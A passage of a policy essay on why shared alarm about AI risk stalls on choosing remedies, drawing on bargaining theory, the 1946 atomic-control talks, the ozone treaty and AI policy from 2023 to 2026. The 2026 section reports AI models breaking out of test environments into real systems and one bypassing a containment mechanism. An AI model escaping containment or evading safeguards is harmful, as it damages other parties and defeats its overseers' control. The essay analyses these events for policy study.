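The winner can compensate the loser with a side payment. If L is −60 and W is 10, a payment of 35 leaves both sides with −25, and neither has a reason to hold out. This has the same effect as equal tax shares in Alesina and Drazen's model. Governments could compensate a chip maker for lost sales, or a business for the loss of a recalled model it depended on. But a payment can't compensate people who expect the other side's remedy to end in extinction.

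People who disagree about what will work may be able to agree on a test. Suppose each side is 80% confident that an experiment will support its own remedy, and both promise to adopt whichever remedy the experiment supports. Each side values the deal at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, much better than the −60 it would get by conceding. Both find the deal attractive because they predict different results. However, both must trust the experiment, and it must produce a result before disaster strikes.

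Negotiators can also combine several issues in a package, so that each side gives way on what matters less to it. For example, supporters of open weights might accept strict tests for the most capable models in return for a guaranteed right to publish weaker ones. The treaty to protect the ozone layer was such a package. Even when negotiators are free to offer compromises, agreement may be slow. Fearon notes that when each side hides the least it would accept, both may hold out to show that they need better terms.

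A focal point is an option that stands out, so each side expects the other to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that such options can settle a bargain even without a strong reason to prefer them. In the battle of the sexes game, a focal point would raise the chance of a match from 48% to 100%. Fearon thinks that international institutions help to create focal points, because negotiators can look back to earlier agreements. For example, an AI treaty might copy a limit that some countries already have in law. But a focal point may favour one side, and governments that expect this will compete to set the precedent.

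Pressure can help as well. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks made their main concessions just before the American government's negotiating authority from Congress expired in 1967. In the Uruguay Round of the 1980s and 1990s, negotiators let such deadlines pass, so a deadline works only if people believe it is final. Countries can also threaten to make an agreement without the one that is holding out, as France and Germany did to Britain during talks on the Single European Act, a treaty to complete Europe's common market. This would not work against the United States or China, because an agreement to limit AI would achieve little if either stayed out.

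Finally, the sides can adopt the minimum they all accept, such as incident reports and independent tests, and keep arguing about the rest. This is easier than choosing a winner, but it may reduce the pressure to settle. In the illustration with L at −60, if the minimum halves λ from 2% to 1% a year, the average wait doubles from 27 years to 54. The world gains time, but the chance of disaster before a full agreement remains 54%. Alesina and Drazen likewise find that partial attempts to control a deficit can hasten full reform or delay it.

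The minimum steps that everyone can accept are most valuable when they also show people whether the remedies they oppose would work. If reports from independent tests lowered each side's estimate of the chance that the other's remedy would fail, from 70% to 30%, the chance that disaster comes first would fall from 54% to 18%.

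## Two precedents: atomic weapons and the ozone layer

In two earlier cases, governments broadly accepted that a technology was dangerous and then argued about the remedy. In 1946 they tried to agree on how to control atomic weapons and failed. The treaty they signed in 1985 to protect the ozone layer set no limits, but two and a half years later they agreed on limits that worked.

### The American and Soviet plans of 1946

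In December 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Only the United States then had atomic bombs. The first detailed American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, came from a group of experts that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bombs.

The experts thought inspectors alone could not stop a country from turning peaceful plants into bomb factories. They wanted a UN agency to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, while governments kept safer activities such as research and power stations. The agency would spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized one would reveal its intentions, and the others could respond using the plants on their own territory.

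The United States would hand over its knowledge, factories and bombs in stages. According to the transition chapter of Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the order of the stages might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked. The experts left the order to negotiators. They also assured American readers that the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down partway, which a Soviet reader could take as a warning.

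President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position. Baruch kept the agency but made the plan tougher. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that one of the agency's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium. The United States, he said, would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once a system of control and punishment was working. He also insisted that no country could veto the punishment of a violator, although the UN Charter let each of the five permanent members of the Security Council block such action.

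Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the steps in the opposite order. Every country would renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would then have three months to pass laws punishing violations on its own territory. The proposal included no international inspection, and the Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto.

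### How the order of steps decided who bore the risk

Both governments said they wanted to eliminate atomic weapons and set up some form of control. The order of these two steps mattered because either side might withdraw halfway through.

| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Inspectors enter the Soviet Union and survey its uranium | The United States destroys its bombs |
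| Position if the plan then collapses | The United States knows where to find Soviet mines and plants, and still has its bombs | The United States has no bombs, and Soviet sites are still secret |
| Who bears the risk | The Soviet Union | The United States |

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the order of steps the United States proposed a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could stop early after giving up very little. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, made the same criticism at the time. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

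Suppose a completed agreement is worth 10 to each side, and the side that goes first loses 30 if the other then quits. It should go first only if it sees at least a 75% chance that the other will carry on. If the two sides could divide the process into ten equal exchanges, the first mover would risk only 3 at a time, and a 23% chance would be enough. Bombs are fairly easy to divide in this way, but secrets are not, because the Soviet Union cannot take back the location of a factory once inspectors have found it.

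The public argument was mostly about the veto. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the veto the only major disagreement. Gromyko had even accepted that inspectors could take routine decisions by majority vote. But Wallace and other critics thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, by war if necessary, regardless of the Security Council's rules. Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that it was hard for him to compromise.

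### Whether any plan could have worked

The negotiators did get closer on inspection. In June 1947 Gromyko proposed an international commission with its own inspectors, who would visit mines and plants periodically and investigate suspected violations. Goldschmidt, then scientific adviser to the French delegation, recalls in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that he told colleagues the proposal had raised the chance of an agreement from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. But the Soviet Union still wanted the ban in force first, and the UN commission rejected the proposal in April 1948.

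That autumn the Soviet Union offered to start the ban and the inspections at the same time. This should have settled the dispute over which came first, but the two sides still did not agree, because the Western governments wanted an international agency to own and run the plants and the Soviet Union would not allow it. Soviet forces were also blockading West Berlin, which left little goodwill between the two sides.

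The strongest evidence that no plan would have succeeded is what the two governments were doing outside the talks. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up in the week before the vote on Baruch's plan. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's papers to show that he followed the negotiations closely and approved a call for inspection in November 1946. But he also needed the Soviet position to look reasonable, so this does not show that he wanted a deal. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

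Many American officials were also reluctant to give up their atomic weapons. The United States was bringing soldiers home from Europe and relied on the bomb to deter the large Soviet army. The officials also expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. Each side thought that delay helped it, unlike in a war of attrition, where delay usually hurts both. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American government had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

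Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. They think that better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough, and that success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's early death or two powers of roughly equal strength. They also argue that no timetable could have solved the problem of inspection, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb.

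I'd be wrong to treat the quarrel about order as a separate obstacle, because distrust caused it. 

If the two governments had trusted each other to finish, they could have accepted either sequence. Disagreement over the remedy may still have prevented a more limited agreement. Goldschmidt says the Western experts were so attached to international ownership that they never considered the Soviet inspection plan on its merits. He doubts that either power would have given up the bomb, but thinks serious talks might have left them with a few bombs each and an early agreement to build no more.

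The American stock grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Governments later adopted weaker measures, including the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Both relied on the kind of periodic inspection that the West had rejected. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one authority with a monopoly. The partial measures also had drawbacks. Summerscales's *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026) reports that some countries used American help with peaceful atomic energy to develop weapons.

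### The ozone treaty without limits

The ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet light. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy it. In 1980 the UN's environment programme, UNEP, recommended that governments both use much less of the two main CFCs and not increase the capacity to produce them.

When governments began to negotiate, they split over which remedy to make binding. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a ban on most CFC spray cans, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. Each group was proposing roughly what it already did at home, so its own remedy would cost it less than the other's.

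Each side was also right about the weakness of the other's remedy. European factories had spare capacity, so they could have increased production for years under a cap. A ban on spray cans would have cut emissions quickly, but growing use in refrigerators and foam could have offset the reduction. The *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (Council of the European Communities, 1991) later described the Community's early controls as "of limited effect".

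Neither group gave way, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no binding limits. It committed its members to cooperate on research, monitor the ozone layer and share information, according to *Vienna Convention*, published by Turkey's Directorate of Climate Change. The Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer* says that doubts about the science and the available technology also made the early talks difficult.

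### What changed before Montreal

Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. The discovery alarmed the public and made delay harder to defend. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, CFCs were strongly suspected of causing the hole, but scientists had not yet proved it.

Industry had changed its position too. In 1986 the main American association of CFC producers and users endorsed international limits. Its members expected their own government to regulate them anyway, and a treaty would bind their European competitors as well. The largest producer, DuPont, thought it could develop substitutes if regulation created a market for them.

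The negotiators also replaced the choice between a spray-can ban and a capacity cap with a limit on the total amount of CFCs that each country produced and consumed. Each government could decide which uses to cut. This kept the European idea of covering all uses and the North American demand for real reductions. The two sides then disagreed mostly about the size of the cuts, which was easier to compromise on. The United States had wanted eventual cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community had begun by offering little more than a freeze.

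They settled on a 50% cut. Members would hold CFCs at their 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut them to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below it from mid-1998. They would also freeze halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992.

Trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members and, later, some products that contained them. A country that refused to join would therefore lose customers and could not profit by taking over production that members had given up.

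Poorer countries that used very little could delay the cuts by ten years. This did not satisfy China or India, which joined only after richer members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay for the change. The fund was a side payment to countries that had done little to damage the ozone layer but could have undone the effect of the other members' cuts.

Governments then tightened the limits as evidence showed worse damage to the ozone layer. In 1992 they agreed that developed countries would stop producing halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports in *Fit for 40* that countries have now stopped making more than 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

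Disagreement over remedies probably delayed binding limits on CFCs by years rather than decades. The science, industry's interests and the terms of the deal all changed between 1985 and 1987, so nobody can say how much each contributed to ending the delay.

### What AI shares with each case

| | Atomic weapons, 1946 | Ozone, 1987 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the remedy | The United States would lose its monopoly, and the Soviet Union its secrecy and its chance of a bomb | Modest, because companies could develop substitutes | Small for reports and tests, very large for a long halt |
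| Who had to agree | Two governments above all | The main producing countries at first, and eventually nearly every country | The United States and China above all, with a few companies and chip suppliers |
| Verification | Inspectors inside a closed and hostile state | Records from a small number of factories, with air measurements as a check | Feasible for large groups of chips, very hard for algorithms |
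| Rivalry | Military, with each side hoping to gain from the weapon | Commercial, with nobody gaining power from a damaged ozone layer | Both commercial and military |

AI is most like the atomic case in that two powers distrust each other and one has a lead it doesn't want to lose. China, which has already dismissed American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, could see an early survey of its data centres much as Stalin saw inspection. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this in their draft treaty by giving both countries the same deadline for bringing their chips under monitoring. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause before any deal, so the stronger side would take the first risk, as in Gromyko's plan. That risk is smaller with AI, because a country can restart training much more easily than it can replace bombs it has destroyed.

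A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and even fewer make advanced AI chips. Trade rules could therefore put pressure on countries that stay outside an AI agreement, as they did under the ozone agreement. A limit on research compute is also a number, so negotiators could set a mild limit first and tighten it later. They couldn't do that if the only choice were between banning superintelligence and building it.

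Checking compliance with an AI agreement would be harder than it was for ozone. The *Montreal Protocol* counted chemicals in bulk and left out those inside finished products, so nobody had to inspect every refrigerator. Violations could also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air. Technology may help, as it did with atomic weapons. Summerscales says that satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling eventually got around the Soviet refusal to admit inspectors.

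The incentives also differ. American officials concluded that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country joined, because the harm fell on Americans too. A government would see the same kind of benefit in restraining AI only if it expected superintelligence to escape everyone's control. A government that expects to control superintelligence will see it as more like the bomb, and perhaps more valuable. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas AI's strategic value has no obvious limit.

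Neither precedent fits the way AI is made and sold. Governments owned the atomic programmes of the 1940s, and CFCs were a small part of the economy. Private companies build AI, more than a billion people use it, and no harmless substitute does the same work. AI has caused no disaster on the scale of Hiroshima, though even Hiroshima did not lead to an agreement.

Timing may be the most important difference between AI and ozone. Ozone damage built up over decades, so governments could begin with a 50% cut, learn that it was too weak and strengthen it five years later. If AI's dangerous stage lasts only months, governments may not have time to strengthen a first agreement that is too weak.

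## What happened when AI's dangers were acknowledged, 2023 to 2026

In the spring of 2023, AI researchers and company heads signed two public statements about the dangers of AI, ten weeks apart. Only one proposed a remedy, so their reception is a rough test of whether people who agree about a danger get stuck on what to do about it.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the first text, an open letter, on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Companies were to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the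 heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

Some people who feared AI didn't sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in its development, for different reasons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in spring 2023 to speak freely about the danger, thought a halt was unrealistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short.

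The Center for AI Safety published the second text on 30 May. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not commit signatories to anything. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and Russell.

No frontier company paused in response to the letter. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July, Musk launched an AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing the letter.

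On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They promised to test their models, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In October President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and share their safety tests with the government. In November the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits on anyone.

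This fits the idea that people agree more easily on a danger than on a remedy, but it doesn't show that the statement caused any of these steps. Vice President Harris had met the heads of four AI companies at the White House on 4 May, before the statement appeared. The commitments also required little, and *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* observed at the time that the companies may already have been following most of them. Biden's order had legal force, but President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025.

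One lasting result of Bletchley was the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries nominated advisers. The report describes what AI can do, its risks and the known ways to reduce them, but does not recommend policies. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which may adopt useless rules if they act on weak evidence but may leave people unprotected if they wait for better evidence.

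Many governments probably found the report easier to support because it made no recommendations. But that omission is weak evidence of a deadlock, because scientific assessments often leave policy to politicians. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does the same, and governments have still adopted many climate policies.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Two Californian bills, both introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, are a better test because legislators had to decide whether to impose specific duties. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

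People who had called AI an extinction risk split over the first serious attempt to turn that concern into law. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. OpenAI and Google opposed it, although OpenAI's Altman and Google's Hassabis had both signed the 2023 statement. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk, who had signed the pause letter, backed the bill but called it a tough decision.

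Anthropic first asked for amendments to the bill, and Wiener made several of them. He removed a proposed state agency and no longer let the attorney general sue a company for careless practices before they had caused harm. These changes weakened the bill considerably but gained only lukewarm support from one frontier company. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but added that it wasn't certain.

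Another dispute was about open weights. SB 1047 made a developer responsible for taking reasonable care that its model did not help cause a catastrophe. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others feared that this would discourage companies from publishing their models' weights, because a developer can't control what strangers do with a copy. Wiener amended the bill so that the duty to shut down a model covered only copies the developer still controlled, but this did not satisfy the critics.

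| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (enacted in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations, if they earn over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write it, publish a version and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | Allowed |
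| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly independent audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days in most cases |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

Wiener therefore kept the parts that require companies to disclose what they do and dropped those that could stop them. The fines also fell. A company that had spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have been fined $100 million under SB 1047, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

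In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he later signed, also covers only the largest models, and its main duties apply only to large companies. That objection can't have been decisive, unless he thought it mattered only when the duties were heavy. He more likely signed SB 53 because a year of work had produced a bill with much less to oppose. A group of experts he had appointed, which Li helped to lead, had recommended transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI and Meta reacted mildly when he signed it.

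Legislators removed the divisive parts and the rest became law, as the disagreement account predicts. But the divisive parts were also the expensive ones. A company that opposed SB 1047 because it feared the cost would have behaved the same way as one that sincerely thought the remedy was wrong.

### The break-ins and the resignation of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the industry slow down together, according to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Within weeks, a series of accidents made the proposal look more urgent.

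That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, and Anthropic had reported four cases by the end of September, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

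The break-ins were the kind of warning many people had been waiting for. AI systems had done something dangerous that their developers had not intended, and it had happened outside the laboratory and harmed other companies. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that members of Congress demanded urgent action. The White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but chose not to publish it.

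But people drew different lessons from the same events. Delangue, whose company was a victim, took them as proof that defenders need open models. Amodei wanted slower development and more outside scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic thought at first that better containment and monitoring would let them continue. The open-weights letter also appeared in July, as did the employees' warning about the pace of AI, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covers alongside the break-ins. The warning made the danger harder to dismiss but didn't settle which remedy to choose, much as Grace had said of Hiroshima.

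On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, mainly over the prospect of AI that improves itself. By the next day his post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One person can account for several views, but few warnings about AI had spread so widely. Coxon gave up money to say what he thought, because he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. That made his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, which is how many people explain similar warnings from the heads of AI companies.

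### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that weekend. Huamani outlines the plan's three steps. First, frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators. Next, the companies would coordinate with each other, helped and regulated by the United States and other democratic governments. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China. Each step is harder than the one before, because a company can take the first alone, while the last needs the consent of a rival power.

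Altman had partly anticipated him. Days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements and international methods for deciding when to slow or stop development. Altman now said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because precautions such as monitoring have significant costs. He thought the precautions were well worth it and that American competition was no excuse for recklessness.

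Hassabis said the direction was right but "the details need working through". Musk reposted the essay with the comment "Dario is right". Earlier that year, both had proposed ways to test frontier models, Hassabis through a standards body and Musk through rival companies. The companies were discussing whether to audit each other by the end of September, according to the Center for AI Safety.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but he did not want a handful of companies to control the process. He wanted other countries, other businesses and universities to have a say. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared Amodei's aim but thought that Anthropic made AI more dangerous by treating its model Claude too much like a person. An agreement about pacing would not settle that objection.

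Zuckerberg and Huang rejected a coordinated slowdown and preferred to rely on liability and the market. On 23 September Sanders unveiled his bill to ban superintelligence, which went much further than anything Amodei had suggested. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wanted much less and soon praised the companies for taking responsibility themselves.

Some critics objected to who was making the argument as well as to the argument itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, and wanted regulation. But Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to go public, and Karpf did not think the company's head should decide how fast everyone else could go. This is part of the same dispute about power, since someone can accept a slower pace and still object to the leading company setting it.

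By mid-September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all publicly favoured slowing down in some form. Their companies still did not announce a joint slowdown, which suggests that a lack of sympathy for the idea was not the only obstacle. Part of the explanation may be that "pacing" covers everything from extra tests to a cap on research compute, and they had not agreed on which measures to take. Hassabis's remark about the details seems to support this. Rivals that want to work out such details together also have a legal problem.

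### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, less than a week after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers would then pay more or get a worse product. A joint decision to delay better AI models could look like such a restriction, even if the companies made it to prevent a catastrophe. The subscribers would have to show that the companies had actually coordinated. Similar public statements are not enough, since rivals often reach the same view separately.

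The companies' legal risk grows as their agreements become more specific. Four leaders who say that AI should develop more slowly have agreed on almost nothing, but a court might examine an agreement among them to adopt a 15% cap on research compute starting in January. The law therefore discourages the conversations they would need to plan a slowdown together. It does not stop a company from slowing down alone, and it would not stop Congress from ordering all of them to do so.

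Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies talk about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which discussions are legally safe, such as comparing ways to contain a model during tests. Guidance probably could not protect an agreement to delay releasing models.

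### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump brought the companies together at the White House, where they signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because Trump prefers that name (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). That same day, he ordered federal agencies to use it.

The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella had welcomed pacing. The companies made four commitments:

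1. Monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including any danger from cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and make sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. Have an internal team check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee all this and receive the auditors' reports.

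They also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The document said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it set no deadlines or penalties and created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

The accord brought together people who had spent two weeks disagreeing in public. Each side could support it because each expected something different to follow. Zuckerberg and Huang, who opposed a coordinated slowdown, could sign because the text doesn't mention the speed of development. Amodei could sign because outside auditors were close to something he already wanted. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as a success for Trump's leadership.

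The signatories did not have to change much. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies, and that the leading developers already had controls meant to stop models from launching cyberattacks. Those controls do not always work. OpenAI had disclosed in August that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. The accord's second and third commitments could help, because an auditor may find a flaw that the developers missed.

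They would help less if managers ignored the auditors' findings. While Altman was giving a speech that same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to break into other systems. A board committee that hears directly from auditors might have taken those warnings more seriously, but the accord cannot make the committee act on them.

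The promises also closely resemble those of July 2023, when seven companies agreed to let independent experts do some of their testing. Four of the seven (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) signed the new accord more than three years later. The accord goes further by adding board oversight and asking auditors to check a company's controls as well as its models. But the federal government's main response, after a string of break-ins and a very widely read resignation, was still a set of voluntary promises.

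### From October to December

On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for cooperation, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping. The United States and China had started a dialogue on AI in September, but the last step of Amodei's plan had lost the support of Trump, the one person who could begin formal negotiations for the United States.

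Two days later, Trump named four officials to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Congress has granted it no powers, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). By the middle of the month it had begun work on a 120-day timetable and told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Without legal authority, the task force has to rely on the president's influence over companies that want his favour. That influence can be considerable, as it was when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in June.

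The Center for AI Safety's newsletter of 13 October covers the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. The same issue also covers a clash over strategy among AI safety advocates. The Center judged that the November midterm elections favoured candidates who support AI regulation. A more sympathetic Congress could pass stronger laws from January 2027, but AI safety advocates will not all ask it for the same thing.

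At the end of November, Amodei set out his five principles for a federal law and announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model. OpenAI also wanted to pace development, as Mowshowitz discusses in his commentary, but neither company's position bound the other.

Deadlines were added to the accord on 3 December, 65 days after it was signed. The six companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these promises remain voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

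The dates are still useful. Before December, a company that had done nothing could say it was working on the accord, but in January anyone will be able to ask which companies have hired an auditor. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor is independent, what it is allowed to examine and whether it has found anything. A company could meet every deadline without making its models safer or developing them more slowly.

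### Which proposals were adopted

The table sorts the main proposals by their status in early December 2026. Its last two columns are rough judgements of each proposal's support among people who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, and its cost to the frontier companies.

| Proposal | What happened | Support across the camps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopted with legal force** | | | |
| Published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Law in California, with similar laws in New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Broad | Low |
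| Yearly independent audits | Law in Illinois, with audits from 2028 | Broad | Low |
| **Adopted without legal force** | | | |
| Outside auditors, internal safety teams and board oversight | White House accord | Broad | Low |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed | Broad | Low to moderate |
| Dialogue between the United States and China | Begun in September 2026 | Fairly broad | Low |
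| A short delay before training or using a new model | Anthropic only | Divided, since many think it too short | Moderate |
| **Not adopted** | | | |
| Federal power to block a dangerous model | Several competing proposals | Divided | High for a company whose model fails |
| Legal limits on research compute or on using new models for research | Proposals only | Divided | High |
| Six-month pause of 2023 | No frontier company complied | Divided | High |
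| International agreement to slow or halt AI | No formal negotiations | Divided | Very high |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bill introduced, with little chance of passing | Deeply divided | Very high |

Europe belongs partly in the first group. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act goes further than the American state laws, but it doesn't limit the pace of development or ban superintelligence.

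Governments and companies adopted the measures most camps could accept and not those that divided them, roughly as one would expect if disagreement over remedies were the obstacle. California's first bill failed and a narrower one passed. Federal promises covered auditors but not the speed of AI development. However, the cost to companies would predict almost the same outcomes, since nearly all the broadly supported measures are cheap and nearly all the divisive ones are expensive.

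The two explanations are also hard to separate because cost causes some of the disagreement. Disagreement could be the immediate obstacle and still persist partly because of financial interests. Someone whose company would lose a year of progress under a cap has a stronger motive to doubt that a cap would work. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that faster development requires, and Huang says the market can handle safety. He may be sincere, but nobody can tell from his words how much of his view comes from evidence and how much from his business interests.

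Cases where cost and support predict different outcomes are more informative. The three chip bills would be expensive for Nvidia, but they have broad support and have come close to becoming law. This favours the disagreement account, since broad support seems to be outweighing a large company's losses. But the bills would burden Chinese AI companies much more than American ones, so they don't show that Congress would impose similar costs on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

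Anthropic's delay is also weak evidence that acknowledging AI's dangers involved some sacrifice. The company gave up a modest amount of time, though no law or agreement with its rivals required it to.

The lack of a federal law on incident reports and independent testing is harder to account for with either explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each proposed national standards of some kind, and supporters of much stronger remedies generally want at least this much. The companies have already promised to do some of it, so a legal duty would require little more of them. Part of the delay comes from disagreement over details, such as whether a government agency, a private evaluator or an industry-funded body should do the testing. This resembles the dispute between a spray-can ban and a capacity cap before the ozone treaty. Lawmakers could begin by requiring only incident reports,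 as California did.

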